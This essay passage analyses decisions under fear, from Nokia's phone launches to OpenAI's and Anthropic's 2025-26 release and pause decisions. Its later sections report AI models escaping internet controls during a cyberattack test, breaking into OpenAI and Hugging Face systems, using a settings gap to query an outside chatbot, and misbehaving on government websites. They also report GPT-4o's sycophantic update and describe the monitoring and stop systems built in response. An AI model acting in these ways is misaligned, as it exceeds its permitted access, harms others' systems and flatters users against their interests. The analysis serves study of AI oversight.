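The N97 is the clearest case of a product that Nokia should have held back. One top manager called its quality a "total fiasco" and said that anyone who used it could see that it did not work. Another said that the problems came as a surprise. If both were right, at least one top manager had not heard about faults that were obvious to any user. However, Vuori and Huy do not reconstruct the launch decision, so it is unclear who approved the phone and what they had heard about it. There is much less evidence about this decision than about the night before the Challenger launch.

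Nokia had rushed its previous phone, but the same frightened company held back the next one, the N8. It kept testing the phone and concluding that it was not good enough, although competition was fiercer than in 2009. According to one top manager, these delays led the board to look for a new chief executive. Even with the extra time, the N8 was not as easy to use as its rivals, probably because more testing could not fix Symbian's weaknesses.

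### Bad news in a chain of command

A simple calculation shows how a chain of command can amplify fear. Vuori and Huy sorted Nokia's staff into six levels, with the chief executive at the top. If everyone reports only to the level above, a warning from the lowest level reaches the chief executive only if five people in a row pass it on. Suppose each normally does so with a chance of 0.9, and fear lowers this to 0.7 (both figures are invented). The warning's chance of arriving falls from

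0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

to

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17.

Fear has made each person 20 percentage points less likely to pass on bad news, but it has made the chief executive 42 points less likely to hear it, because anyone in the chain can stop it. If the person at the bottom could tell the chief executive directly, the chance of the news getting through would be 0.7 even with the fear.

Communication at Nokia was less rigid than this, since the software units also dealt directly with top managers. But the interviews suggest amplification of this kind. Many middle managers privately judged the schedules impossible, while the company planned as if they were feasible. Nobody recorded the private estimates at the time, so the size of the difference is unknown. A company today could measure such a difference by comparing anonymous staff forecasts of a launch date with the official date.

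This differs from the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA, which can happen without anyone hiding anything. It may also explain why hierarchy made so little difference in the laboratory, where the appointed leaders could not end anyone's career.

A few people at Nokia did speak up. One software leader, who had worked there for over 15 years and earned millions of euros, confronted top managers openly, but colleagues said the company sidelined him. One unafraid person is therefore not enough if others can ignore that person, as they could not ignore a reviewer with a formal veto.

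### Fear or ambition

A calm, ambitious manager might also have lied, because projects were more likely to get money if their managers promised early dates and more likely to lose it if they admitted delays. Vuori and Huy raised this explanation with their interviewees. One answered that he had known silence would hurt him more later but still could not make himself speak, and he compared this to putting off a visit to the dentist. His answer fits Loewenstein's account of hot states, in which attention narrows to immediate relief.

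Other examples sound more calculated. One software unit kept quiet about its expected delay because it thought another unit would fall behind schedule first, which would let it ask for six extra weeks without taking the blame. Some managers openly discussed whether to tell their superiors about problems. Fear and self-interest would have led to the same behaviour in most of these situations, so the interviews cannot show how much each contributed.

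The fear was also probably not a temporary state. It lasted for years, and the chairman's reputation for shouting went back to his time as chief executive. Vuori and Huy argue that people felt afraid repeatedly rather than continuously, whenever they met or imagined what they feared. On that account, each tense meeting put managers in a hot state, but the expectation of such meetings was part of the company's culture, so a manager who had learned to stay silent might do so even when calm.

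### Remembering a failure

The first interviews took place two years after Nokia had replaced its chief executive, when everyone knew that the company had lost, and knowing the outcome can distort memory. Middle managers may prefer to remember being frightened rather than dishonest, and top managers may prefer to remember that their staff misled them. But research on the empathy gap suggests that calm people underestimate how much past feelings affected them, which would lead interviewees to understate their fear.

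Vuori and Huy took unusual care to check their account. They showed the main findings to 23 interviewees, of whom 21 agreed. They also sent a summary to 331 managers from the period and invited disagreement. Only 37 replied, and 34 of those confirmed the main findings. In 27 follow-up conversations, they asked whether people who had spoken of "fear" had meant the emotion or a judgment about risk, and 22 said they had meant the emotion.

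These checks show that many insiders found the explanation believable, but not that it is correct. People who share a story about their company's failure will tend to approve of a paper that tells it. The documents from before the collapse are better evidence. A Finnish news article in 2007 reported that fear was driving Nokia's employees to join unions, and a former employee described an "atmosphere of fear" in a book written in 2008. Top managers also made unflattering admissions, and one described the pressure they had put on the Symbian developers as "insane".

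It seems likely that fear was common and that bad news often did not reach senior managers. How much this contributed to Nokia's decline is much less certain.

### Other reasons Nokia fell behind

Phone makers had competed mainly on radio technology until the iPhone forced them to compete on software, at which Apple and Google were already strong. Nokia's top team included no real software experts.

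Symbian's design also made every new phone harder to build. Nokia ran 40 to 50 product programmes a year, and its product units kept asking for their own changes to the system. Developers patched the old code to release the next phone, and the patches accumulated. Top managers also chose to keep an in-house operating system, while Samsung adopted Google's Android.

Other established manufacturers did even worse. Between 2007 and 2010, Motorola's share of all mobile phones fell from 14 to 2 per cent, and Sony Ericsson's from 9 to 3. The researchers did not interview managers at either company, but it would be a coincidence if the same pattern of fear had caused all three declines, and the change in technology is a simpler common cause.

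Apple is also an awkward comparison. Vuori and Huy note that its chief executive, Steve Jobs, was worried about Android and notorious for frightening his staff. They suggest that Apple avoided Nokia's problem because Jobs understood the technology and so was hard to mislead. If that is right, a frightening boss does the most damage when he relies on staff to tell him whether a product works.

Vuori and Huy do not claim that fear was the only cause. Their account seems better at explaining why top managers were so badly informed about their own products than why Nokia lost.

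### Threat rigidity

An older theory predicts that organizations become less flexible under threat. Amabile and Conti (1999) define a threat as an external event or circumstance in which people see harm coming to their vital interests. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that a threat has two main effects. It restricts information, because people pay attention to less and use fewer channels, and it concentrates control among fewer people at higher levels. Together, these effects push an organization towards the response it has practised most.

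Staw and colleagues argued that individuals, groups and organizations all become rigid under threat. If so, organizations would show much the same bias as their members. But the argument rests on a review of earlier studies rather than new data, and finding a similar pattern at each level does not show that rigid individuals cause rigid organizations. For example, a company might centralize its spending in a crisis simply because money is short.

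Nokia fits the theory only in part. As the theory predicts, information became restricted and top managers imposed their demands from above. But according to Vuori and Huy, the theory assumes that the whole organization perceives the threat similarly, whereas Nokia's middle managers hardly felt threatened by Apple. Vuori and Huy also deny that fear had narrowed the top managers' thinking. On their account, the top managers stayed on course because they received reports that it was working.

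The wider evidence for the theory is weak, considering that it is more than 40 years old. Vuori and Huy complain that earlier tests inferred threat from measures such as a company's return on assets, without checking what anyone perceived. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a 2025 review in the *Journal of Management*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues concluded that researchers had often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions and core arguments, and had done little to develop it. They call for work on such basic questions as which threats produce rigidity, under what conditions, and how the effect develops over time and across levels.

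The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* reports that threats affected organizations as earlier work predicted, but opportunities did not. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that companies facing a new technology often act and innovate instead of clinging to the old one. In thesis experiments on individuals, Laycock found that threatened participants did worse at a decision task, but were less likely to keep repeating the same choice and responded more to short-term rewards. These results seem closer to Nokia's preoccupation with the next quarter than to rigidity.

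### Would a rigid company ship or wait?

Whether threat rigidity predicts that a frightened organization will release a product depends on the organization's habits. Nokia habitually brought out phones, and it had recently done very well by accepting compromises in the N95's software. The theory would therefore predict more phones on the same old software, and the N97 fits this well. A regulator that routinely asks for more data would presumably react to a threat by asking for even more.

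The N8 is harder to explain. Perhaps Nokia also had a habit of testing repeatedly, or perhaps the company had learned from the embarrassment of the N97. But if researchers can choose the relevant habit after seeing the decision, the theory can explain any decision. A fair test would require them to identify the organization's usual response before the threat arrives.

Prospect theory offers a different reason to ship. People are willing to gamble to avoid a loss, and waiting may seem to guarantee losing the market. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) combine the two theories to predict how decision-makers respond to threats to their organization's legitimacy. Habit and gambling both predict that Nokia would launch the N97, so that case cannot separate them. A better case would be an organization that usually waits and then faces a large loss, because habit would lead it to keep waiting,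 while the prospect of the loss would tempt it to gamble on a release.

### A different account of the same years

Vuori and Huy (2022), in *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions during Strategy Making*, compared Nokia's failure in 2007 to 2010 with its change of direction in 2012 and 2013. They drew on 121 interviews from 2012 to 2018, including 9 with board members and 20 with top managers. Of these interviews, 76 had already appeared in the first study, so the two studies are far from independent.

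In the first study's account of the first period, top managers see the danger and press hard for a response, but false reports mislead them. The later study describes them as avoiding the problem. One manager said that they had understood analytically that the strategy needed questioning, but nobody wanted to face the consequences, which included laying off thousands of people. They turned instead to more exciting projects, such as maps and music. The board encouraged this avoidance. One top manager recalled that influential board members had told staff not to touch an iPhone or even use the word in the building.

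Both accounts could be true. Executives may have taken Apple seriously while refusing to accept that Symbian was beyond repair, and the first study quotes top managers who found this hard to admit. But the second study makes it less believable that the executives themselves stayed open-minded. The two studies also draw different emphases from largely the same interviews, which shows how much freedom researchers have when they build an explanation from such material.

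Sally Maitlis and Hakan Ozcelik found similar avoidance in a 2004 study of decisions in British symphony orchestras. Decision-makers tended to put off a sensitive issue, then act in a way that spread distress through the organization, and only afterwards try to contain the distress. Nokia's next board, by contrast, tried to deal with people's feelings before making decisions.

### How the board contained fear

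Nokia replaced its chief executive in September 2010. His successor worked out a new strategy with his team and extensive help from consultants, and in February 2011 Nokia announced that it would make phones running Microsoft's Windows system. By 2012 these phones were selling far below target, and despite the consultants' involvement, top managers had begun to dismiss their doubts again.

Risto Siilasmaa, a board member since 2009, became chairman in 2012. He thought that managers who were afraid of the board would hide facts from it, so he began by changing how the two groups spoke to each other. Under the new rules, people were to debate passionately but respectfully and assume that others meant well. He took aside anyone who broke them. One board member apologized to a top manager in front of the whole board for an aggressive remark at the previous meeting. Presentations to the board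 came to include a slide headed "What keeps me up at night", which gave the chief executive a routine way to report bad news.

The board also kept sending exhausted managers back to study all the alternatives when they wanted to drop all but the two most promising. Board members said that naming the worst outcomes, including bankruptcy, made them less frightening because people could start planning for them.

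Internal analysts, consultants and an investment bank then examined the options, and sometimes two firms studied the same one. The consultants and bankers were less attached to the phone business. Managers also negotiated with possible partners and built prototypes, which gave them a more realistic idea of what each option would involve.

| Option | First reaction | What the managers learned | Decision |
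|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with Windows phones | Strong commitment | Microsoft had little reason to put in more money | Abandon |
| Switch to Android phones | Curiosity and hope | Profits might not come until about 2045, as one executive recalled | Reject as a strategy |
| Sell the phone business | "Oh my God, no way!" | Smartphones were losing money, with no believable route to recovery | Sell to Microsoft for $7.2 billion |
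| Buy the rest of Nokia-Siemens Networks, a joint venture in network equipment | Strong dislike | Siemens would sell its half cheaply | Buy for $2.2 billion |

Vuori and Huy argue that the order of these steps mattered. People first held back their initial reactions, then studied the evidence, and their feelings gradually changed as a result. If they had first talked themselves into optimism and then suppressed their doubts, they might have become even more committed to a failing plan.

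The managers settled on a simple rule for the network business. They would buy Siemens's share below a certain price, sell Nokia's own above a certain price, and otherwise have no preference. This resembles precommitment, since it made the decision depend on a price rather than on how people felt. A rule for releasing a product would be harder to write, because readiness is much harder to measure than price.

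### Was it the process?

The managers eventually chose two options that they had strongly disliked at first, which is some evidence that the process dampened their initial reactions rather than just passing them on. But their circumstances had also changed. Windows phones kept missing their targets, and Microsoft launched a competing tablet and then offered to buy the phone business. Calm managers with no special rules of conversation might have changed their minds too.

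The company also had a different chairman and chief executive, and had already been through one failure. Vuori and Huy acknowledge that the two chairmen's personalities and abilities may have mattered in other ways, but say their informants stressed how differently the two had managed emotions. Because the comparison covers only one company in two periods, nobody can separate the effects of the new procedures from those of the new people.

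Nokia's market value rose from about $6 billion in June 2012 to $25 billion in December 2013. This is weak evidence that its decision process was careful, since a careless process can also lead to a good result. Investors may have been relieved that Nokia had stopped losing money on phones, however it reached that decision. Luck and bargaining also helped. Siemens did not know about the talks with Microsoft and thought Nokia was short of money, which kept down the price of Siemens's share of their joint venture.

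The success may also have affected how people remembered events. Most of the interviews with board members and top managers took place after the two deals, which some interviewees described as "genius" or "brilliance". Tense meetings can seem wise after the share price has risen, just as ordinary nervousness can seem fatal after the earlier collapse. Records from the time support parts of the story. In July 2012 Siilasmaa said publicly that Nokia had contingency plans in case the Windows phones failed, and news of a Nokia Android phone emerged in December 2013, so the company had taken at least that alternative seriously.

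Even if the process worked, it was slow. The managers spent more than a year on the four options, and Nokia's board and its committees met over 60 times in one year. A committee that must decide by Friday whether to release a product does not have that much time. It could still ask for a slide of worries or the case against its preferred option, but the Nokia studies do not show whether those steps would work without the months of analysis that followed them.

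## Release and pause decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out in advance what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. One argument for such precommitments is that developers' judgment will worsen under the pressure of a launch or a race, so they should settle the rules while they are calm. This argument applies to whole companies the same reasoning behind a shopper's rule against buying food when hungry.

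This psychological argument is surprisingly hard to find in print, because most people who recommend precommitment give other reasons. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stages of AI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to the goal first, and to help it instead. In 2023 the UK government, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, asked developers to set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to safeguards for each and be prepared to pause if those were not in place. Its reason was that companies could then prepare for dangers before they arose. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the things company policies share. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

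Frimpong (2026) argues in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* that competition can leave a company's ethics reviewers in place but without influence. He cites psychological research on "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing moral concerns while they concentrate on goals such as growth. Ethical fading resembles the narrowing of attention that Loewenstein describes, but it can happen to calm people and last for years. Frimpong's evidence comes from public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. All four face strong competition, so comparing them can't show whether reviewers would have more influence without it.

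None of these works seems to rely on the experiments about hot states. They mostly argue from preparation, organizational research and incentives. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A company prone to hot states can write a rule while calm and be glad of it later. But if the problem is incentives, even a calm board will want to drop the rule once it becomes expensive, so the rule will hold only if somebody else enforces it or rivals adopt the same one.

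### Frameworks as predictions

Company records usually lack forecasts made while calm, but a safety framework is close to one because in it a company predicts its own conduct. In the April 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capabilities would also need safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

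When a company doesn't do what it predicted, there are at least three possible reasons.

| Reason for the gap | What the record should look like |
|---|---|
| Empathy gap | The company departs from its rule while the pressure lasts, then returns to it |
| New information | The change lasts, and calm outsiders with the same facts would mostly agree with it |
| Incentives | The change follows rivals' moves or rising costs, and the company still defends it when calm |

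These signs are imperfect because a framework is also a promise and an advertisement, so a company may publish one it never fully expected to follow. If the company then departs from it, that is evidence about its honesty rather than its foresight.

A rule can also cause mistakes, because a company may learn something after writing it. Suppose pressure would lead a company to make 4 mistakes in its next 20 release decisions, while following a rigid rule would lead to 3 because the facts had changed (the figures are invented). If all mistakes do equal harm, the rule is only slightly better. Letting managers revise it could prevent those 3 mistakes, but it would bring back some of the 4. Ideally, people could revise the rule easily when they are calm but not when they are under pressure. A compulsory delay between proposing a revision and applying it would help.

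### An update that felt "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained the decision in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, run without real users, looked good, and the small share of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who had tried it by hand thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about tone and style than about flattery, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's guidelines said its models should not be sycophantic, but it did not test for this before a release. It gave the good results more weight than the testers'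 vague concerns and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

Nothing in OpenAI's account points to a hot state. It mentions no deadline or rival, and the company had made several similar updates over the previous year. The release procedure seems to explain the decision better. The group apparently shared a standard of proof that gave a measurement more weight than an expert's unease. The testers could raise doubts but had no veto. OpenAI did not report who made the final decision or what each person had thought beforehand, so we can't tell whether the group did worse than its members would have done alone.

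The users may have been in something like a hot state, though. OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Someone who has just read a compliment may rate it higher than she would the next morning. A company that trains on such ratings could act on its customers' momentary preferences even if all its employees are calm. This is speculation, but it would be fairly easy to test by asking people to rate the same answers again a day later.

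Earlier that month, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called a related change a mistake and wondered whether the company was chasing revenue. An unnamed safety researcher elsewhere thought it reasonable to handle such risks through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because they are hard to test before a release. The old category probably would not have caught this update, since it was meant to address large-scale manipulation.

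After the withdrawal, OpenAI made a new prediction that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality would block a launch, even if they were hard to measure and the user trials looked good.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, precommitted the company to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer made that promise. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which the company said were not hard commitments.

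Anthropic gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly, and the strongest security measures might be impossible for one company without state help. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not have helped anyone for Anthropic to stop training.

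The problems with the thresholds are new information, which any rule-maker may encounter. The argument about rivals concerns an incentive, and it was not new in 2026. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without comparable ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which requires the company to acknowledge any such change publicly.

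These exceptions are evidence against an empathy gap. The people who wrote them were presumably calm, and they foresaw that competition would tempt them to relax their standards. They may have underestimated the temptation, as the office workers in Amsterdam did with their snacks. But they would have misjudged what rivals and governments would do, rather than how they themselves would feel.

The procedure for changing the policy was also slow. Under the earlier version, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission. The new version came out the same week the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military use of its models, which must have frightened its leaders. However, such a large rewrite takes much longer than a week, and Anthropic doesn't seem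 to have restored the old promise afterward. Calm leaders facing the same rivals could easily have made the same decision.

That doesn't make the decision right. A promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, and a company that drops its promise at that point gets little protection from having made it. Critics who had relied on the promise had a fair complaint whether or not anybody at Anthropic was in a hot state. The episode suggests that precommitment failed because of a problem that writing rules in calmer times would not have fixed.

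### OpenAI stops and restarts

In July 2026, during an internal test of cyberattack skills, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI starts treating the breakout as a security incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that Astra, an upcoming model, may have Critical cyberattack abilities |
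| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra does meet the Critical threshold |
| By 11 September | Astra is on sale as GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | A model in training sends questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses that its agents had misbehaved on government websites over the summer |
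| 28 September | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | The pause ends |

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the breakout was a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had no plans to release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the strictest rules for development did not yet apply to the model behind the breakout. The failure to predict, under the framework, where the danger would appear was a mistake about what models could do, and people in any mood could have made it.

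OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the August pause. Immediately after the breakout, the company stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet, and reviewed each kind of job before letting it resume. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, for the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. During the pause, the company tested its defences and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools.

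OpenAI's response to the breakout looks more like learning than a scare. The pause was temporary, like the extra cash that companies held after a hurricane narrowly missed them, but it led to lasting safeguards. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The breakout, unlike a hurricane's near miss, was also real evidence of danger.

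OpenAI largely did what its framework predicted for a model that might be Critical. It required its strictest security for all work on Astra and kept many jobs paused until they met the new standard. However, the framework left the company to judge when safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is a general weakness. It reports a search of developers' frameworks and related research that found numbers fixed in advance for how capable a model must be before a company has to act, but none for how good the safeguards must then be.

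This matters a lot for the precommitment argument, because a threshold may take the decision to stop away from people under pressure, but the same people must then decide when to restart, while every week of waiting costs money and rivals carry on. If pressure does worsen their judgment, it will probably do so when they make that second decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also counts risk evaluation, including how much risk to accept, among the stages with unresolved problems.

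### Thirty minutes and two and a half hours

OpenAI's August announcement included a prediction specific enough to check. If monitoring showed a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams would get an urgent alert. They were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

On 20 September, a model training on search tasks found a gap in its environment's settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later. 日本時事新聞 reports that the job stopped only after two and a half hours.

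The engineers may not have recognized the event as a critical breach at first, or they may have lacked a quick way to stop the job. Either could explain why the expensive run continued, even if the engineers weren't tired or reluctant to interrupt it. OpenAI's response makes it fairly plausible that they lacked a quick way to stop it. The company built a central system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. Research jobs also stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

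The automatic stop takes the decision away from people, as software did when it set mortgage interest rates. Control Room only makes a decision easier to carry out, so a manager who doesn't want to stop can still fail to give the order.

### Reasons to hold back

A decision to pause deserves as much suspicion as a decision to speed up. Fear can make people too cautious, and a pause can bring praise, calm angry employees or discourage lawmakers from intervening. OpenAI had all of these motives in September.

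The order of events is not quite clear. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story carried by KQED, places the decision to pause hours after the disclosure of 25 September. OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September, the day a model reached the chatbot. If so, embarrassment over the government websites can't have caused the pause, though it may have hastened the announcement. Both dates could also be right if OpenAI stopped some training jobs on the 20th and more on the 25th.

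OpenAI had also been under other pressures for weeks. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes an all-staff meeting at which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with rival companies. The meeting followed resignations and warnings from former researchers. Demand for Astra was also so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power may give up less by delaying its next training run. But OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, and a rival could have used those 11 days to catch up.

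OpenAI faced a similar decision with GPT-6.1 Astra as with GPT-4o, but this time it delayed the release. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that researchers had voiced concerns about the new version. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that persistence against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

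In 2025 OpenAI promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch, and this time they did. That is some evidence that the company had learned. But the announcement came three days after the disclosure about government websites, and the day before both a White House meeting with AI executives and OpenAI's developer conference. Releasing a model known for ignoring its limits that week would have been bad for business. OpenAI's incentives and its new rule both favoured waiting, so this case doesn't show whether the company would follow the rule when the two conflict.

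### The review process of November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by OpenAI staff and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

The extra stage could weaken a hot state by spreading the decision over time. Excitement on the day a model finishes training may have faded by the time the company considers a public release. But employees who have used the model for weeks may have grown attached to it, and reviewers late in the process would then face more pressure. The reviewers also follow the same news, face the same rivals and often have the same financial interest in the company, so a single event could affect them all at once.

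OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a possible remedy. Since November, four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, have assessed OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest and on what they may publish. Outsiders don't lose a bonus if a launch is delayed. However, a reviewer who can veto a release protects a committee much better than one who can only report on it. The arrangement's effect also depends on whether the assessors stay independent after months of sharing offices with the people they assess.

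In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead, whereas Thiokol's engineers had found themselves trying to prove that Challenger was unsafe. However, OpenAI called the safety case an aspiration, and a company can produce a long document without meeting that burden.

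### Anthropic slows down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, and he asked the whole industry to slow down. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that only one of Amodei's three proposed steps, letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, was a commitment. The other two were requests to everyone else.

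The essay appeared at an emotional time. The researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a few days earlier, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation. Altman joined the call for a slowdown the same day (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

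Trent (2026) is more cynical. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* argues that warnings about catastrophe have always been Anthropic's marketing, and that slowing the frontier would protect the companies already there from competition. It's reasonable to suspect a leading company of urging caution for commercial reasons, but this explains the request to rivals better than it explains a delay that Anthropic imposes on itself.

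On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The company would also hold back general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Smaller-scale research would continue.

In February Anthropic argued that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone, but nine months later it delayed its own training without waiting for an agreement. If the February policy is read as a prediction, Anthropic this time acted more cautiously than it predicted. The delay doesn't flatly contradict the policy, which by *Time*'s account allowed a delay if Anthropic led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. The six-week delay was also much shorter than the open-ended pause the old policy could have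 required.

Each of the three reasons could explain this gap. The breakout at OpenAI had given every developer new information about what agents could do. The incentives had also changed. OpenAI had already paused, rival chief executives had publicly endorsed a slower pace, and a company that had asked others to slow down would have looked foolish if it never did so itself. Fear among the staff may have contributed, but a sudden scare is the least convincing of the three reasons, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and it came 11 weeks after his essay. However, research on the empathy gap suggests that executives recall their own past feelings poorly.

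The announcement also included a small experiment in precommitment: Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to speed up its capabilities research. The wait presumably gives staff time for testing, but it would also let their initial excitement about a model fade before they used it for that research. Because the wait applies automatically to every model, it doesn't depend on staff noticing that they are excited.

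### Disagreement and resignations

According to Trent, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of catastrophe within ten years above 10 per cent. Hubinger nevertheless stayed at the company, while Coxon left. In late November *Axios* reported a different division at Anthropic, in which some employees thought that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Amodei rejected as absurd the suggestion that he favoured surrendering human free will.

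Lasting disagreements like these make hot states harder to identify. Jackson and Yariv showed that a group whose members weigh the future differently can plan to wait and then go ahead, even if no member has changed their mind.

Resignations can also change a company's decisions without changing anyone's judgment. In an invented example, a committee of five decides by majority. Three members each have a 0.7 chance of favouring a release, and two sceptics each have a 0.2 chance. The committee approves about 51 per cent of the time. If the sceptics resign and the company replaces them with people like the other three, it approves about 84 per cent of the time. The company has become less cautious, but this isn't a hot state, because it won't fade with time. In practice, a public resignation may also make the company more cautious by alarming colleagues, customers and lawmakers, as Coxon's seems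 to have done.

### Questions for the person who decides

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a check on the decision-maker instead of the model. They worry that people increasingly make safety decisions under time pressure, and that AI can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company really understands.

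Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who decides must explicitly claim to understand enough to do so. To support that claim, she must show that she can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it and revise it when the evidence changes. She must show the same understanding of the system, the decision and the way the company has framed the choice. She also lists what she does not understand and whether that matters. The form includes a place for unease, which Barrett and colleagues treat as a clue to flaws in the argument. OpenAI's testers felt this kind of unease in April 2025 but had no way to report it that would stop the launch.

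Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on a well-known argument that advanced AI would kill everyone. They were able to apply it and found that it improved the analysis. They did not test whether the questions measure a real person's understanding or help someone under pressure. A manager desperate to ship might answer fluently and still give too little weight to the danger. The questions would probably work best if somebody outside the launch team judged the answers and could delay the release.

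With a small change, the same questions could provide evidence missing from all of these episodes. OpenAI's August announcement does not name the people who decided on the pause, and neither company appears to have published what individual leaders recommended before its decisions. Both companies also wrote their accounts afterwards, for the public. Two months before a launch, each person involved could write down which findings would make her delay it and how likely she thinks she is to stick to that. She would then answer again on the eve of the launch, before the meeting and without seeing her old answers.

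Comparing her two sets of answers would show whether her standards had slipped, and her forecast would show whether she had expected it. Comparing her answers with her colleagues' and with the final decision would show how the committee had affected their judgments. An assessor could read the sealed answers a year later, when they would no longer embarrass anyone or help a rival. Because new facts could also have changed her answers, the assessor would ask a few calm outsiders to judge the same evidence.
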